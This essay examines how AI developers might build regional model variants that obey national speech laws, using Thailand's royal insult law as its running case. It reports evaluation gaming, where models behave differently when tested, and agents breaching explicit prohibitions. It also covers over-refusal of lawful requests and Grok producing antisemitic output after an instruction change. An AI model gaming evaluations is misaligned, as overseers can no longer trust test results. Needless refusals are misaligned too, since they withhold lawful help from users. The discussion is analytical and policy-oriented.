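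A developer could also confine the disputed pages to removable parts of the model, as in FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. Each owner of a private dataset starts with the same model, trained on public text, and uses the dataset to train an extra module without handing over the data. The finished model combines the modules and selects which to use for each piece of text. Leaving out a module removes what its dataset contributed, with no retraining. Adding the modules raised the public model's average score on 31 tests by 41%. The institute designed FlexOlmo to handle licences and confidential data, but a developer could train a module on criticism of the Thai king and use it everywhere except Thailand.

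Overlapping laws would increase the number of modules needed. If Thailand and Pakistan both forbid a page, it can't go into a module that the developer uses in either country, so each combination of countries that forbids some pages needs its own module. With *n* countries there are 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 possible combinations, which is seven for three countries and more than a billion for 30. Most would have no pages, and many others might have too few to train a useful module.

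Rathi and Radford describe a related method, gradient routing, which directs what a model learns from labelled text into a chosen part of its weights. In principle it tolerates labelling errors better than deletion does, because the model can learn to recognise similar unlabelled text. That would be useful for speech laws, where classifiers are bad at judging borderline cases.

A developer could also keep every page and label its legal status. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested this general technique, called conditional training, in 2023. They scored text for toxicity, leaked personal information or poor programming style, then put one marker before acceptable text and another before the rest. The model learned which kind of writing followed each marker. When the researchers began a request with the marker for acceptable text, the model produced much less of the unwanted kind. If the markers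 showed legal status instead, the service in Bangkok would begin each request with the one for text that is lawful in Thailand.

Labels suit speech laws better than deletion does. If a classifier wrongly labels a history of the Thai monarchy as unlawful, the model can still learn facts from it. If Thailand repealed Article 112, the service could stop using the marker that day. But the model would also learn what kind of text breaks each country's law, and anyone who could change the marker could ask for such text. Labels don't help with data that is illegal to possess or copy, because the developer still keeps the data. Korbak's models were small, and each had to learn only one distinction rather than the speech laws of 190 countries.

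Rathi and Radford also tried a filter that falls between deleting text and labelling it. The model could read the unwanted words as context but wasn't trained to predict them. This fits fairly well with a law that punishes publishing an insult but not reading one. The model may still learn a good deal about the words, so the researchers also tested replacing them with a placeholder.

### Changing only how the model answers

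With regional post-training, the developer starts from one pretrained model and trains a variant for each country to answer differently. Ball and Hackemann point out that written guidelines make this easier. A developer who trains the model to follow guidelines can change its behaviour by editing the text and training again, while one who relies on people's ratings of answers has to collect new ratings.

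OpenAI has said the most publicly about such variants. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) announced a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. The same day, Albergotti reported a more sensitive project. OpenAI was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the brother of the UAE's president. The details were still undecided, but the chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

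The Emirati public would keep the global version of ChatGPT, except for content that local law prohibited. OpenAI planned to tell users when a request triggered such a restriction. The UAE could therefore have both a government model with its own post-training and a public service with local content limits.

OpenAI has promised that localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT omits information for legal reasons, OpenAI says each response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The company will also identify any information it adds. In March 2026 OpenAI described a related commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products through system messages, the hidden instructions it adds to conversations.

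A chatbot that follows a monarchy's political line would be hard to reconcile with these promises, but they may not apply to one built for government staff, because they cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' accounts to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. Some limits apply to every version, including a ban on using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes".

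The *Model Spec* also makes an exception for law. Localisation must not override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI needs some such exception to operate in countries whose laws conflict with its rules. But a government could then get a political change to the model by passing a law, and users' main remaining protection would be the notice that something was missing.

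Companies can also restrict a single feature by location. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, the safety team at X, the social network where Grok runs, announced new limits. For all users, the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also geo-block the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where that was illegal. The announcement didn't list those places, so users couldn't check how X had interpreted each country's law. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok altogether.

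Developers can also easily vary hidden instructions by region, but the effects are harder to predict than a filter's. Ball and Hackemann recount that after changes to Grok's instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. A developer who added a paragraph about Thai or Emirati politics to every conversation would need to check how it affected answers on other subjects.

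### One leaflet, two users

If a user in Bangkok and another in Sydney both ask for a leaflet mocking Thailand's king, what each receives depends on how the developer made the regional variants of its model.

If the developer trained regional copies of a filtered base model, the service sends the two requests to different copies. The Australian copy was trained on the restored pages, so it can write a leaflet with names and figures. The Thai copy lacks those details but may still write a vaguer leaflet that breaks Article 112. To comply with the law, the developer would have to train the Thai copy to refuse such requests or filter its answers, and it could have done either without removing any pages. The missing pages would mainly affect other people in Thailand, such as a student who wants to know how the state funds the palace.

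If the developer instead uses one model with an output filter for Thailand, both requests could produce the same draft. The user in Sydney sees the draft, while in Bangkok the filter blocks it and displays a notice that Thai law restricts the answer. The student can still learn about palace funding if the filter is narrow enough. For a law that punishes what people communicate, this design does more to prevent the offence than removing pages from the training data would, and it withholds less lawful information from everyone else.

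The user in Sydney might still not get the leaflet. Several of the models the Oversight Board tested from an Australian address refused similar requests without a Thai filter. A regional filter can withhold an answer but can't supply one that the shared model refused to write. The developer would have to reduce unnecessary refusals in the shared model before adding the filter in Thailand.

Both designs also depend on knowing where the user is. A Thai exile in Sydney would get the Thai version if an employer's network routed traffic through Bangkok, and a user in Bangkok could get the Australian version with a VPN. Courts have accepted some evasion of geo-blocks, so these errors needn't rule out the approach. A company that checked identity documents to try to prevent them would create a worse problem, because it would hold a list of named people who had asked for material that insults the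 king. Even a log of blocked requests could endanger users if the Thai police obtained it.

Neither design works if the weights are published. Anyone can run the shared model on their own computer without the filter, and a user in Bangkok can download the Australian copy as easily as the Thai one. Albergotti notes that open models are becoming small enough to run on smartphones, and that dissidents could distribute versions trained to question authoritarian rulers.

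### One model that looks up local law

A developer could instead have a single model find and apply the user's law, as Kolt and colleagues propose. The developer would put the rules for choosing a jurisdiction in the hidden instructions or in the software around the model. The system would estimate that one user was in Bangkok, retrieve Article 112 and perhaps some court judgments, and decide whether the draft leaflet insulted the king. For the user in Sydney, it would search Australian law and find no such offence.

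This approach makes it easier to keep up with changes in the law, since the developer only has to update the database. The system could also show users which country's law it had applied, so they could correct a wrong guess. Kolt and colleagues want companies to disclose the jurisdiction and areas of law they build into a system, and to let outside researchers see the instructions it runs on, with trade secrets removed if necessary. They also propose testing systems for legal compliance before and after release, and requiring certification in some high-risk fields.

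If the system always believed users who corrected their location, the legal check would have little effect, because the person in Bangkok could write "I am in Sydney" with less effort than setting up a VPN. But if the system never believed them, the exile on the wrong network would have no way to correct the mistake.

Finding the law is also easier than applying it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, criticises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to make obedience to law a basic design goal for AI agents. She argues that a system trained to satisfy the letter of a law may evade its purpose. For example, it might write a leaflet about "a certain king with a famous fortune" and treat that as compliant. To follow the spirit of the law, a system has to work out the law's purpose, which requires the moral and social judgement that relying on law was supposed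 to avoid.

Following the spirit of Article 112 could be worse for the user than following its letter. If the system concluded that the law was meant to protect the monarchy from criticism, it might also refuse to write a polite essay on palace spending. A cautious system with access to the Thai courts' broad readings of the article would have a reason to refuse.

Another problem, according to Kolt and colleagues, is that legislators usually expect a law to be enforced only some of the time. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit could be too slow for a passenger in a medical emergency. Thai prosecutors have presumably charged only a tiny fraction of the people who have said something rude about the monarchy. A chatbot that checked every request would apply the article to jokes and drafts that nobody else would have seen.

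Developers may also be unable to train a model to obey the law reliably. Hernandez Delgado points to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, and others in which AI agents violated explicit prohibitions. She calls the danger "performative compliance", where a system appears lawful during an evaluation but behaves differently afterwards. For a leaflet, an ordinary mistake is probably more likely, but a regulator who relied on a single round of tests could miss either problem. Checking answers with separate software would give the developer some protection if the model failed.

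The case for an AI model following the law is weaker in some countries than in others. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case on the legitimacy of laws that democracies make through open and accountable procedures. They prefer such laws to rules that a company writes for itself. That argument gives little support to a decree by a ruler whom citizens can't remove or criticise. It is more convincing for rules that protect people from each other, such as those on fraud or unsafe products, than for rules that protect a government from its critics.

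### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. The highest are root rules, which users and outside developers can't override, and which mostly prohibit things such as causing physical harm or violating laws. Kolt and colleagues describe the document as requiring compliance with applicable laws. The word "applicable" doesn't settle which country's law counts when somebody in Sydney asks for a leaflet about Thailand.

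System rules rank below the root rules, and OpenAI can vary them with the product or with characteristics of the user, such as age. The user's country would fit naturally among those characteristics. If a system message said that the user was in Bangkok, the user couldn't override it by claiming in the conversation to be in Sydney. This would make it harder for users to evade local law, but also harder for them to correct a wrong location.

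OpenAI also states that a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. This is sensible if acting could injure someone. But if a local speech law conflicted with a root rule that protected the user, the user would get no leaflet, which is what the censoring government wanted.

OpenAI replaced this version of the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the company's general approach to law has probably not changed much.

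Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a central part of training that explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them, and warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution lists many things for Claude to weigh, including the rule of law, legitimate authority, political freedom and access to information. It prohibits Claude from helping businesses act illegally against their own users. It also treats conscience as a backstop in case the law allows something terrible or changes for the worse. It has no procedure for choosing between two countries' laws.

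Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, had a more international source. Kolt and colleagues note that it included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and that the revised constitution doesn't incorporate such texts. A list of human rights wouldn't have determined which law applied to the leaflet either, but it would have given the model an outside standard for judging Article 112.

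The two companies' rules could lead to different results in Bangkok. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should follow Thai law once somebody has decided that it applies. Under Anthropic's, a model has more room to help a demonstrator who understands the risk, though the same discretion would let it refuse a demonstrator in Sydney. The Oversight Board's results don't show which approach works better, partly because the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in its study was older than the new constitution. A fair test would give both companies' current models the leaflet request with the user's location stated, and compare their answers with each company's written rules.

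### A tool that censors could use

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are equally useful to anyone who wants to control information. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Because they accept that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, they define misuse narrowly, as controls that violate internationally recognised human rights or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge them. They cite reports of governments in countries including Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran intervening in AI models or trying to build their own politically aligned ones.

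Regional variants would make this kind of control more precise. Once a company had a filter for insults to the Thai king, it could extend the filter to criticism of the army with little extra work. It could also no longer give the government the excuse that it was unable to treat Thai users differently.

But their argument also supports building regional variants. They warn that developers may apply the most restrictive rules to everyone to avoid the cost of separate post-training. Companies have less reason to do that as regional variants become cheaper. Thai law would then be less likely to restrict users in Sydney, but it would also be easier to apply in Bangkok.

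Whether the user in Bangkok is worse off with a restricted variant depends on what the Thai government would do without one. If it would have tolerated an unrestricted chatbot, the user is worse off. If it would have banned the service, a restricted chatbot that still answers most questions may be better than none. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments can censor in other ways, such as banning foreign models. They also mention that Google once censored its products to enter the Chinese market, which shows that companies may accept censorship before a government has to choose between tolerating a service and banning it.

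Telling users what is missing is the most practical safeguard, but it works much better with output filters than with filtered training data. An output filter can display a notice whenever it blocks an answer. A model pretrained without the relevant pages can't do this, because the service can't determine from a request which facts the model never learned. The student would get a thin answer about palace funding with no warning. The developer could publish a description of the pages it removed, though few people would look for it during a conversation. A government could also prohibit such notices.

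Outsiders therefore need a way to check variants without relying on the developer. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of information suppression that cover many countries, since existing tests mostly cover narrow subjects such as Chinese censorship. Testers could send the same questions from several countries and compare the answers, which would quickly reveal a local filter but not a gap that every variant shared. Ball and Hackemann also want competition between models, so that a user who finds one version evasive can try another. But in a country that licenses only approved chatbots, the alternatives may all have the same restrictions.

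A company could also refuse to implement some laws. Kolt and colleagues think an AI system clearly shouldn't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other unjust laws harder, because a system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as one possible standard. A company that adopted it could announce in advance that it would restrict incitement to violence in Thailand but not criticism of the king. People could challenge that policy more easily than decisions the model made in each conversation, though Thailand might block the service.

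Regional variants would also divide people who now use much the same model. A student in Bangkok and a student in Sydney could ask the same question about the Thai monarchy and get different accounts, without knowing that the accounts differed. Some of this division already exists, since people read different newspapers and live under different laws, and current models vary their answers with the language of the question. OpenAI's rule that localisation may not change the facts would limit the division, at least where the law allowed the facts to appear.

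Some users live in disputed territory. Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea, and each punishes some statements that support the other's claim. An IP address might show that a user is in Crimea, but the developer would still have to decide which country's variant of the model to offer.
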